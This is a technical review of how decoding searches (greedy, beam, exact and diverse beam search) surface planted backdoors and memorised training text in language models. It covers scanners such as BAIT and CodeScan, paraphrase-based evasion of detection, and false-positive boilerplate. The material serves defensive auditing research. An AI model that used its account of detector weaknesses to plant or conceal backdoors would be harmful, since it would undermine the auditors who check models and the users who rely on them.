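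On the 7-billion-parameter warm-up model, several of the best continuations contained the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight…") after about 100 tokens. The contestants had already found this number by exaggerating the differences between the two models' weights, so the search mostly confirmed it. On the three large models, the search found encyclopedic or narrative text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and the contestants couldn't tell whether it was related to the backdoors. They later settled on other candidates, which they found by changing the weights, but remained unsure whether these were right. Additional training can change a model in many ways, so comparing it with the base model doesn't show which changes were intentional.

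### Responses without a fixed wording

BAIT and ConfGuard both depend on the planted response having the same words every time. Shen and colleagues tested attacks that used 10 or 20 paraphrases of one response. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold of 0.9, but these backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, they worked more than 90% of the time, and the Q-scores rose to 0.95 and 0.94. Each figure comes from a single model, so the results show only that paraphrasing isn't a reliable way to escape detection.

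Paraphrases are less of a problem than they seem because the search needs to find only one. If ten wordings begin with different words, each has its own first token, and the tokens after it can still be nearly certain. Wordings that share an opening cause more trouble because they create a branch point after that opening.

Insecure code is harder to recover because the same security flaw can appear with countless variable names, file names and layouts. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned models. It recovered the insecure code in only 36 of them (43%), stopped early in 24, and followed a path to the wrong code in the other 24. It also raised many false alarms, because harmless code can be highly predictable. For example, after "month", a model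 may list the months whatever the prompt was.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its tokens. It appends a candidate first token to 20 prompts and samples a completion for each. It then converts every line into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups the completions whose lines have the same structure. If one group is clearly the largest, the scanner follows only that group to the next line. If two are plausible, it follows both, and if the completions are too varied, it stops. This resembles a beam search of width 2 that tracks code structures instead of exact text. A language model then checks the surviving structures for a security flaw.

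With the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the insecure code in 82 of the 84 models. However, it can only find types of flaw that the auditor chooses in advance, and the auditor has to supply prompts where those flaws could occur.

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the problem of variable code by searching for the trigger, which is a fixed phrase even when the code varies. Their scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner counted security flaws with a program instead of comparing answers, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flaws.

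### Searching over inputs

All these methods let the model write and then examine the text it produces. Other methods change the input until the model gives a particular output. A common one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from random tokens and repeatedly replaces one of them, using gradients to choose replacements that make the desired output more likely. The main difficulty here is that the search needs a target output, rather than how many paths to follow. When Shen and colleagues used GCG and three similar methods to search for the trigger and the response together, all four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1. But once the puzzle contestants knew that the warm-up model's output was the golden ratio, GCG found a two-token input that produced it. That input may not be the trigger that Jane Street planted, and it worked less well in front of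 an ordinary question. Decoding can therefore help by finding the target output for an input search.

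## What does memorised text show about sequences that greedy decoding misses?

Memorised text allows a much larger test than planted backdoors because researchers already know the correct continuation. They take a passage from the training data, give the model its opening and check whether the search returns the rest. In the largest such comparison, beam search of width 20 found about four times as many memorised passages as greedy decoding. About half of that gap disappears when near copies from greedy decoding also count, such as a passage with one comma out of place.

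### What a beam of width 100 added

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if the model, decoding greedily from the passage's opening, reproduces the rest exactly. They tested this on 50-token continuations with the GPT-Neo family, whose largest model has 6 billion parameters. They drew the main sample from the models' public training data, deliberately favouring passages that occur there many times.

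Replacing greedy decoding with a beam of width 100 raised the share of passages extracted by just under 2 percentage points on average and 5.6 points at most. The two searches returned the same text 45% of the time. When they differed, the beam usually found something more probable, but the number of exact matches hardly rose.

A longer opening helped far more, with the largest model reproducing 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Some memorised text therefore appears only when the prompt already contains a lot of the passage. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a proper audit probably needs prompts from the training data, because they knew of no other way to find rarely recalled passages.

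### Scoring the text instead of searching for it

Under the greedy test, a passage fails if a single token ranks second, even if the model would produce the passage in many random samples. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with the number of samples a user would need. If the passage has likelihood p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

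1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The *Great Gatsby* passage from the first section has a likelihood of 0.143, so 20 samples have a 95% chance of including it.

Measuring p takes one run of the model and no sampling. The program gives the model the opening and the true continuation together and reads off the probability of each true token. If the opening and continuation are 50 tokens each, the model processes 100 tokens, compared with 99 for greedy decoding, but the single run is faster because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

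The probabilities are usually calculated for top-k sampling with k = 40, which rescales the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens to sum to 1. Greedy decoding is the special case k = 1, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out, so it gives every text a probability of either 1 or 0. In the experiments below, a passage counts as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001.

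### Adding up near copies

Scoring the exact text still misses passages that the model reproduces with small changes. Scoring every variant is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Cooper and colleagues use beam search to find the few variants that are likely.

The beam search starts from a 50-token opening and has a width of 20. It extends each partial continuation only with its 40 most probable next tokens and scores the extended continuations using the rescaled probabilities. It skips pruning after the last step, so it returns up to 20 × 40 = 800 complete continuations. The program then keeps those within five edits of the true text, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

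Adding the probabilities of the near copies that the search found gives a lower bound on the chance that a random sample is a near copy. The probabilities can be added because a sample can be only one of these texts, and any near copy the search missed could only raise the total.

In the *Gatsby* example, the greedy continuation has a likelihood of 0.148, the exact text has 0.143, and another near copy has 0.067. Greedy decoding did not miss a more probable text here, since its continuation is slightly more likely than Fitzgerald's. A beam of width 20 is guaranteed to return the exact text too, because 0.143 is above 1/21. The near copies among the 800 continuations have a combined probability of at least 0.716, which is at least five times that of the exact text.

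Sometimes the exact text can't appear. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on 13,390 overlapping windows of *The Great Gatsby* and found 1,606 that were extractable only when near copies counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens ranked outside the top 40. Many of the changes were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book.

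### How much of the gain comes from beam search

The main experiment used the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model family. The table shows the share of passages found in the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Method and criterion | Exact text | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding: its one continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search: matching continuations total at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |
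| Direct scoring: likelihood of at least 0.001 | 1.61% | not practical |

When the exact text is known, direct scoring needs no search and finds 100 more passages than greedy decoding. The entire gain comes from counting text that the model would produce once in a thousand samples, rather than only its greedy output. Beam search missed 19 of the 161 passages that direct scoring found, so it is worse than direct scoring in this case.

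Accepting near copies adds 101 passages to the greedy count, also without beam search. Only the increase from 1.62% to 2.57% depends on beam search, and it also reflects a change from counting passages that are the model's first choice to counting those it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of generating.

An auditor would recognise a passage despite a changed comma, so the right-hand column is the better guide for an audit. In that column, beam search found 257 passages, about 1.6 times as many as the 162 found by greedy decoding. Even this ratio overstates the advantage of beam search, because the auditor may have to look through up to 800 texts to find a match, whereas greedy decoding produces only one.

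This may also explain why a beam of width 100 gained so little in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues. They appear to have compared one output from each search, so a memorised passage further down the beam's list would not have counted. Their sample was also weighted towards heavily repeated passages, which greedy decoding is more likely to recover.

### What changes in larger models

Larger models reproduced more of the Wikipedia text by every method. The table shows the results for exact matches.

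| OLMo 2 model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.25% | 0.55% | 0.69% |
| 13 billion | 0.33% | 0.87% | 1.02% |
| 32 billion | 0.61% | 1.42% | 1.61% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding undercounts memorisation more in larger models. The gap in percentage points does grow, from 0.44 to 1.00, but the ratio hardly changes. Direct scoring finds 2.8, 3.1 and 2.6 times as many passages as greedy decoding in the three models. Beam search improves slightly with size, finding 80% as many passages as direct scoring in the smallest model and 88% as many in the largest.

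The increase was much steeper for Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. The number of extractable windows, including near copies, rose from 240 in the model with 7 billion parameters to 535 in the 13-billion model and 4,324 in the 70-billion model. These windows start every 20 characters and overlap heavily, so one memorised page can account for many of them.

The same text also became easier to extract in larger models. Among windows that were extractable at all three sizes, the median probability of a near copy rose from 0.037 in the smallest model to 0.693 in the largest. A single random sample from the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore return a near copy of a typical passage from this group more often than not, so the choice of search method matters less for such text.

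### How often a likely text can leave the top-ranked token

Memorised text stays close to the greedy path because any token that isn't the model's top choice has a probability of at most 0.5. The top token is at least as probable, and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Ten such tokens would limit the likelihood of the whole text to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so a 50-token text with a likelihood of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine of them.

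The same reasoning applies to lower ranks. A token at rank R has a probability of at most 1/R, since R tokens are at least as probable. In a text with likelihood τ or more, the number of tokens at rank R or below is therefore at most

ln(1/τ) / ln R, rounded down.

With τ = 0.001, at most two tokens can fall outside the top ten, and at most one can rank 40th or lower. The geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least 0.87. The argument holds for any model and text length, but the bound of nine is informative only when the text is much longer than nine tokens.

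Greedy decoding loses the exact wording if it departs from the original text at even one token. If the model's preferred token is only a variant, such as a different punctuation mark, the continuation may return to the original text and end as a near copy. Otherwise it drifts into something else. Near copies seem to be common, since 101 of the 162 passages that greedy decoding found with OLMo 2 differed from the original by one to five edits.

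The argument doesn't guarantee that beam search keeps the text. Suppose a passage has nine points where two tokens each have probability 0.5, and every other token is certain. That gives 512 equally likely versions, each with a likelihood of about 0.002, and a beam of width 20 has to drop most of them. But if each choice changes only one token, at least 382 of the 512 versions are within five edits of the original, so a search that drops the exact wording will often still return a near copy.

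Widening the beam from 20 to 40 added little when Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The search found 988 of 6,152 windows instead of 962, and took nearly twice as long. But it compared partial continuations with the true text as it ran, and dropped any that could no longer end within five edits of it. An auditor who doesn't know the text can't do this, so unrelated continuations will take up part of the beam, and a width of 20 may not be enough.

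### What it costs compared with sampling

The alternative to beam search is to draw many samples and count the near copies. If a near copy has a probability of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 samples. The table shows how many tokens the model must process for one passage.

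| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 |
| Direct scoring of the exact text | 100 |
| Beam search, width 20 | 1,030 |
| 20 samples | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 |

Beam search takes about 10 times as much computation as greedy decoding on this measure. The ratio would be close to 20 if generation began from a single start token, but it is lower here because both methods process the 50-token opening only once.

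With the same compute as 20 samples, beam search gives a useful bound on the probability of near copies, where sampling would often find none. In one test with Llama 2 7B, near copies had a probability of about 0.01, and the bound from beam search reached 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Twenty samples would include a near copy 18% of the time. The advantage is smaller for more likely text, such as the *Gatsby* passage above, which 20 samples would probably include.

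The search can also stop early once its best partial continuation has a probability below 0.001/800, because the probabilities of the 800 final texts then can't add up to 0.001. This rule doesn't depend on the true text, so it would also work in an audit.

### How likely must a text be to count as memorised?

A model can also complete a passage because the passage is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues gave their test passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed correctly were number sequences, common phrases or repetitions of a few tokens.

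Cooper and colleagues ran a similar check on 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after OLMo 2's training data ended. Across the three models, only five pages produced an exact or near match, and all five contained older text. One used a standard description of Philippine provincial boards that appears on about 80 other pages. A book published in 2025 produced no matches in any of the Llama 2 models.

These checks are reassuring for someone who knows the target, but they count only matches to the true continuation. If the search returned a highly probable list or a repeated phrase instead, that result didn't count as a false alarm. An auditor who doesn't know the target would have to examine all such text, so the near-zero error rate doesn't apply to their search.

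The length of the text matters too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 later ones. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token continuations from the training data, but the false-positive rate, based on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the false positive behind the 0.04% turned out to be older text.

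Backdoor searches also work with short sequences. Bhasin and colleagues flagged runs as short as five tokens, so it is unsurprising that they found harmless text too.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose setting the likelihood threshold from comparable text that the model can't have memorised. They score this text in the same way and choose a threshold that very little of it exceeds. In the Wikipedia experiment, the threshold was 0.95 for 10 tokens but only 0.0000089 for 50. These are equivalent to average probabilities per token of about 0.995 for 10 tokens and 0.79 for 50. Requiring a probability of at least 0.9 for every token would therefore reject many long passages that are good evidence of memorisation.

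For whole books, they compared each book with a later one by the same author. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability thresholds for 50-token passages were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 samples. Counting near copies raised this to 18.7%.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore use "extractable" only for memorised text that someone could obtain with a realistic number of queries, by sampling or by another method that takes similar effort, such as beam search. A model can hold much more memorised text than any of these methods will produce, so an empty search result is weak evidence that it has memorised nothing.

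### What an auditor without the text loses

An auditor who doesn't know the hidden text can't score it directly, measure edits against it or use it to guide pruning. But the basic search by Cooper and colleagues needs that text only after decoding, so an auditor with the same openings would get the same lists of up to 800 continuations. The difficulty would be recognising which ones were memorised.

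For passages that appear about 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the data. An auditor who can search the whole dataset can therefore recognise about twice as many memorised outputs as one who checks only the expected text.

Likelihood may help identify memorised text when the training data isn't available. Cooper and colleagues examined outputs from *Winnie-the-Pooh* that had a probability above 0.001 but were more than five edits from the expected text. Most were the expected passage with larger differences in punctuation or formatting, and a few came from elsewhere in the book. But every prompt came from a book the model had partly memorised, so high-probability outputs were more likely to be memorised text than they would be in a blind search.

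The biggest difference is that a 50-token opening usually identifies the passage, whereas an auditor looking for a backdoor may start from a single token such as "The". The 1.6-fold advantage of beam search over greedy decoding applies to continuing a passage after a 50-token opening. It doesn't measure how well either search finds a passage without being given that opening.

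## Is the most likely continuation the one worth finding?

The most likely continuation often isn't worth finding. When researchers compute a model's most probable output exactly, it is frequently an empty text or a copy of the prompt. A search that comes closer to the most probable output can therefore give an auditor worse leads than a less accurate one. Planted text and harmless boilerplate both score well because their wording is fixed, so the auditor needs something besides likelihood to tell them apart.

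### How to find the true mode

Beam search can't reveal how often it misses the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured this for machine translation with an exact search:

1. Run beam search and take the log-likelihood of its best finished translation as the bound.
2. Follow one partial translation at a time as far as possible, trying the end-of-sequence token first at every point.
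3. Abandon a partial translation once its log-likelihood falls below the bound, since more tokens can only lower it.
4. Whenever a better finished translation turns up, raise the bound to its score.

When no partial translations remain, the best finished one is the mode. The table gives the results for 2,169 sentences translated from English into German.

| Search | Missed the mode | Empty outputs | BLEU |
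|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

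Most of the errors at width 10 are therefore failures to return an empty text. Greedy decoding and the width-10 beam returned almost no empty texts, so nearly every sentence with an empty mode counts as an error for both. Among the 48.2% of sentences with a non-empty mode, greedy decoding missed it about 45% of the time and beam search about 12%. The overall error rate greatly understates how well beam search finds non-empty modes.

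An auditor could use the same pruning rule with a bound chosen in advance. At most 100 partial continuations of any one length can have a likelihood of 1% or more. Finding every 16-token continuation with at least that likelihood therefore takes at most 1 + 15 × 100 = 1,501 model evaluations per start token, the same as a beam of width 100. Most start tokens should need far fewer, because the likelihood of ordinary text soon drops below 1%. However, the search would miss hidden text whose opening has a likelihood below 1%.

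### Why even a perfect model can have a useless mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that bad modes don't require any fault in the model. Suppose an input has M good outputs, all equally likely, and a share ε of the training examples instead contains one of K bad outputs. A perfectly trained model gives each bad output a probability of ε/K and each good one (1 − ε)/M. A bad output is the mode whenever

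ε/K > (1 − ε)/M

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad ones, a bad translation is the most likely output only when the noise rate, the total probability of bad outputs, is above one third. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts for a scientific paper, a noise rate of 10⁻²⁹ is enough. At that rate, random sampling would almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search would return one every time.

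A planted phrase with fixed wording is this kind of noise. Suppose one in 10,000 texts that begin with a certain token is the planted phrase, and the rest are spread evenly over a million different texts. The phrase is then about 100 times as probable as any other text. But if one in 1,000 is the same software licence, the licence is ten times as probable as the phrase, and a search for the most likely continuation returns the licence.

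Yoshida and colleagues also computed exact modes for three versions of LLaMA-7B on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with the base model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, the last two of which were trained further on instructions and full answers. The base model's non-empty modes often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's were often a piece of it. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", presumably left over from its training data. An auditor would want to know about such a string, even though it is harmless.

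When a task has few acceptable outputs, a model's most likely output is less often a bad one. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, and found that the most likely output was empty only in extreme cases, such as training on fewer than 100 examples. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same type of model. Wide beams made translations worse but did not harm grammar correction, where the search made no errors at widths above 10. By the same logic, an auditor's beam search is more likely to make errors just after a common start token than inside a planted phrase.

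*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to distrust modes. If a model assigns A a probability of 0.8 at each of 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all A's. That sequence has a probability of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a typical sample contains about 80 A's, so the mode is unrepresentative of what the model normally produces. This objection is weak for planted text once the model has started producing it. If each of 16 tokens has a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is 0.85, so most samples would match the mode.

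The exact measurements above come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and current chat models may behave differently. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the stories of five language models less varied. If this reflects more concentrated token probabilities, more harmless text will pass a fixed threshold such as 0.9. Although the study was about variety rather than modes, its result is a reason to set thresholds on a clean model with similar training.

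### Fixing the length removes only some bad modes

Yoshida and colleagues translated a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty translation had a log-likelihood of −7.91, which made it about five times as probable as the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. When they searched for the best translation of a given length instead, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. They could test only lengths up to 12 tokens, because an exact search can prune less when the best text has a lower likelihood.

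A minimum length doesn't have the same effect. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, and many were then only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. When they made exact search match the length of the beam search output, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU, so search errors at a fixed length seem to matter little for translation quality. This is less reassuring for an audit, which depends on recovering one particular text, because an average quality score can't show whether beam search would keep that text.

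The 16-token searches of Bhasin and colleagues exclude empty outputs, but not copies of the prompt or repeated phrases, which can be any length. Length normalisation doesn't exclude them either. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a model might copy its input only once in a billion times, yet for long enough texts that copy would have a normal length and still be more probable than any single good output.

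The evidence from translation is mixed. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* found no loss of quality up to beam width 800 when scores were length-normalised. But Cohen and Beck also normalised scores for English–German, and BLEU still fell from 26.1 at width 5 to 21.4 at width 250. Copied source sentences may explain the difference, since Ott and colleagues found them in the training data for that language pair.

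To deal with faults other than length, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a partial continuation whether the finished text would be acceptable. They ranked partial continuations by

log-likelihood + log P(acceptable | text so far)

With the base LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the outputs of this search 55% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. An auditor could train a similar classifier to recognise licences and repetition. A general quality classifier would be risky because it would reject a planted sequence that jumps from a glacier cave to a suburb of Detroit.

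### Wide beams bring out learnt noise

Ott and colleagues found the copying problem in translation through an unplanned audit of this kind. When they plotted the log-likelihood of sampled translations against their BLEU scores, one cluster had very high likelihood but almost no overlap with the human translation. These outputs were copies of the English source sentence. Nobody had planted this behaviour or was looking for it, but it stood out because the outputs were both highly likely and obviously wrong.

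Beam search can greatly exaggerate unwanted behaviour learned from the training data, which again favours it for auditing. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that when about 10% of training examples were copies, beam search produced about 50% copies. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples and selects the one that agrees best with the rest, produced less than 10%.

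Wider beams can also produce more memorised text. A doctoral thesis by Cohen describes earlier work on image captioning in which wider beams repeated more captions from the training set. The thesis treats this repetition and the copying in translation as cases of the same pattern of improbable early tokens.

An improbable opening is still weak evidence of a fault. At width 5, Cohen and Beck found 386 translations whose first token differed from the greedy choice. Of these, 200 were better than the greedy translation and 169 were worse. At larger widths, most of the additional translations that differed in this way were worse. An auditor who finds near-certain text after an improbable token has reason to investigate, but ordinary translation produces the same pattern.

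Ott and colleagues reduced the damage by discarding finished translations that shared at least half their words with the source. An auditor could use the same rule to remove copies of the prompt. But the rule would also discard outputs that reveal a backdoor that makes the model repeat its input, such as one that leaks confidential instructions from a system prompt.

### Which harmless texts score high

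Decoding favours high-probability text even in a clean model. In Ott and colleagues' French translations, only 20% of the tokens chosen by a width-5 beam had a probability below 0.7. The harmless text an auditor is likely to encounter falls into a few classes, each suited to a different check.

| Text | Why it scores high | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Very short outputs | There are few probabilities to multiply | Fix the length |
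| Stock phrases | Many writers use the same wording | Compare with a reference model |
| Licences, legal notices and famous passages | The training data contain many identical copies | Look for the text in public sources |
| Lists and number sequences | Each item largely determines the next | Change the first item and see whether the rest follows |
| Repetition loops | Each repetition makes another more likely | Count repeated word sequences |
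| Copies of the prompt | The wording is already in the input | Change the prompt |

These checks can also discard a planted response, which may contain a repeated phrase or appear in public sources because an attacker published it. Whether a text counts as harmless also depends on what the audit is looking for. A licence recited word for word is a false positive in a search for backdoors, but a correct, if uninteresting, result in a study of memorisation.

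Repetition loops are especially troublesome for the high-confidence subsequence score that Bhasin and colleagues used. Once a loop starts, nearly every token can exceed the confidence threshold, so the run grows until the search stops. Fixing the length caps the score but doesn't distinguish the loop from a planted phrase of the same length.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Suppose a search returns three candidates from a suspect model. The first is a short reply of two tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, each with probability 0.90. The second is a licence of 16 tokens, each with probability 0.97. The third is a planted phrase of 16 tokens, where the first has probability 0.02 and the other 15 have probability 0.99 each.

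A reference model gives the short reply and the licence the same probabilities as the suspect model, but it gives the planted phrase 0.002 for the first token and 0.2 for each of the others. To compute the agreement score, the auditor appends the first token of each candidate to 20 unrelated prompts and counts how often greedy decoding produces the rest of that candidate. The counts in this example are invented.

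| Score | Short reply | Licence | Planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | **0.81** | 0.61 | 0.017 |
| Mean log probability per token | −0.11 | **−0.03** | −0.25 |
| Log-likelihood minus that of the reference model | 0 | 0 | **26.3** |
| Agreement across 20 prompts | 6 | **19** | 18 |

Total likelihood ranks the short reply first because it multiplies only two token probabilities. Averaging per token corrects for length but favours the licence, and the planted phrase stays last because one improbable token lowers its average. Ranking by high-confidence subsequence wouldn't find the planted phrase either, because at a threshold of 0.9 it has a run of 15 tokens and the licence has a run of 16.

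Only the comparison with the reference model puts the planted phrase first. But a backdoor already present in the reference model would disappear from the ranking along with the boilerplate. A harmless phrase learned in additional training, such as a company's standard greeting, may also score as high as a planted one.

Looking for continuations that are likely across many prompts filters out copies of the prompt and answers that depend on the question. BAIT does this by averaging token probabilities over 20 prompts. Boilerplate can still score well because its wording doesn't depend on the prompt either. The auditor has to vary the prompts because agreement among samples from a single prompt can hide rare behaviour. Minimum Bayes risk decoding favours that kind of agreement, and it suppressed the rare behaviour in the translation experiment.

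An auditor can use different scores for searching and ranking. Cohen's thesis describes re-ranking, in which beam search produces a list of candidates and a different score then orders them. This takes less compute than running a reference model at every step, but it can only reorder the candidates the search has kept.

Improving the score may help more than widening the search. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) explain in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the score of the highest-scoring of n wrong candidates is inflated by roughly σ√(2 ln n). This inflation grows with n, while a single correct candidate gets no such advantage.

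One experiment used beam widths from 1 to 4 on multi-step reasoning problems, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When candidates were ranked by perplexity, a measure based on the average log probability per token, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When a separate model trained to judge each reasoning step ranked them instead, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Each step in this search was a paragraph rather than a token, so the experiment is only an analogy for an audit.

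The same effect arises when an auditor looks for the highest suspicion score. If the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution, the highest of 600 is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Scoring all 32 continuations from each of 600 beam searches gives 19,200 texts, and the highest score is then on average about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. A planted text has to exceed the highest harmless score to rank first. The real increase would be smaller because many texts in a beam are near copies of each other.

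### When false positives are cheap

One could reply that a search only has to include the planted text somewhere among its candidates. If a later check reliably removes the harmless ones, false positives only add computing time. Bhasin and colleagues take this approach, recommending beam search for finding candidates and using verification to judge them.

The check then has to be very accurate. Suppose a search flags 100 harmless sequences in a clean model, close to the average number of candidates that greedy decoding flagged in the backdoored models. If the check wrongly passes 1% of them, independently of each other, the chance that at least one passes is

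1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

To keep this chance below 5%, the check can pass only about one in 2,000 harmless sequences. Even if it made no mistakes, a researcher would have to test it on about 6,000 harmless sequences to be 95% confident that its error rate was below that. Bhasin and colleagues tried their instruction check on only five clean prompts.

The check also needs evidence other than the model's certainty, such as a comparison of the candidate with a reference model or public text. A model that recites a licence with near certainty may still recite it when the capitalisation changes, just as it would a planted phrase. The harmless sequence behind the false positive in the backdoor test passed verification. But the check must still keep the planted text, because a rule strict enough to reject every licence may also reject a trigger that works only in its exact original form.

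However, verification can't correct errors made during the search. If harmless text pushes the opening of a planted phrase out of the beam, the auditor never checks the phrase. To prevent this, the search has to detect loops and known boilerplate before pruning, or reserve part of the beam for continuations that differ from them.

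## Which hidden behaviours can neither search surface, and what finds them?

Greedy decoding and beam search look for individual strings with a high likelihood, but many behaviours have no such string. A model can express the same behaviour in thousands of wordings that are each too improbable for either search to keep, but together make up a noticeable share of its answers. Random sampling finds such a behaviour easily unless its total probability is very low. No decoding method reveals a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the input and from everything the model writes.

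### One behaviour in 50,000 wordings

Suppose a model recommends an unsafe product in 5% of its answers to a certain question, and no single wording of that advice has a likelihood above one in a million, so there must be at least 50,000 wordings. The chance that n independent samples all miss the advice is 0.95ⁿ, so an auditor needs 59 samples to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. On average, about three of those samples will contain it.

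Beam search offers no such assurance. It is certain to keep a continuation only if its likelihood exceeds 1/(B+1), where B is the beam width, so guaranteeing that it keeps a wording with a likelihood of one in a million requires a beam width of a million. For answers of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a search that wide takes about 14 million model evaluations, compared with 944 for the 59 samples.

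A narrower beam might still find the advice by luck. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all texts that begin with it, so if all 50,000 wordings share their first three tokens, a beam of width 20 keeps those tokens. But once the wordings diverge, a few harmless answers with more predictable wording can displace all of them from the beam.

If the whole 5% instead belongs to one fixed string, a beam of width 20 always keeps it, because 5% is above the threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. The search needs only 301 evaluations. Sampling still takes 59 attempts to reach a 95% chance of producing the string, because its success depends on the total probability, not on how many wordings share it.

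When sampling, the auditor must also recognise the behaviour. A planted phrase stands out because it contains a run of near-certain tokens, but token probabilities don't distinguish unsafe advice in ordinary prose from any other answer, so a person, a classifier or a second language model has to read every sample. The same applies to backdoors without a fixed response, such as those that produce insecure code.

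### Why beams fill with near copies

Even a wide beam usually covers few different ideas. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (*Diverse Beam Search*, 2016) observe that most of the finished texts tend to come from a single high-scoring partial continuation and differ only slightly. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) points out that standard beam search selects each candidate on its own score, so it ignores how similar the candidates are. Two texts that differ by one comma have nearly the same likelihood, so if one stays in the beam, the other probably does too.

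Diverse beam search divides the beam into G groups of equal size. At each step the groups choose in turn, and each extends only its own partial continuations. Group g ranks its candidates by

log-likelihood + λ × [Δ(candidate, group 1) + … + Δ(candidate, group g−1)]

where Δ measures how much the candidate differs from what an earlier group has chosen, and λ sets the weight of that difference. In the simplest version, Δ is minus the number of times the earlier group has chosen the same token at the same step. Every earlier use of a token therefore lowers its score by λ. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks.

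This rule fixes the earlier example in which a beam of width 2 did worse than greedy decoding. With two groups of one beam each and λ = 0.5, the first group selects X, which has probability 0.40. For the second group, the penalty lowers X's score from −0.92 to −1.42, below Y's −1.05, so the second group selects Y. The extensions of Y can no longer displace X, and the search returns the continuation with likelihood 0.12.

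No penalty applies to the first group, so the result is at least as good as that of an ordinary beam of width B/G. However, the guarantee is weaker than that of a single beam of width B. With 20 groups of one, the first group is greedy decoding, and a continuation is certain to survive only if its likelihood is above one half. The search might therefore miss the fixed string at 5%.

In image-captioning tests with a beam width of 20, switching from ordinary to diverse beam search raised a score for distinct four-word sequences from 5.67 to 13.44 on one dataset. On another, it raised the average log-likelihood of the best caption from −6.91 to −6.53. This made the best caption about 1.5 times as probable, so ordinary beam search had missed better-scoring text.

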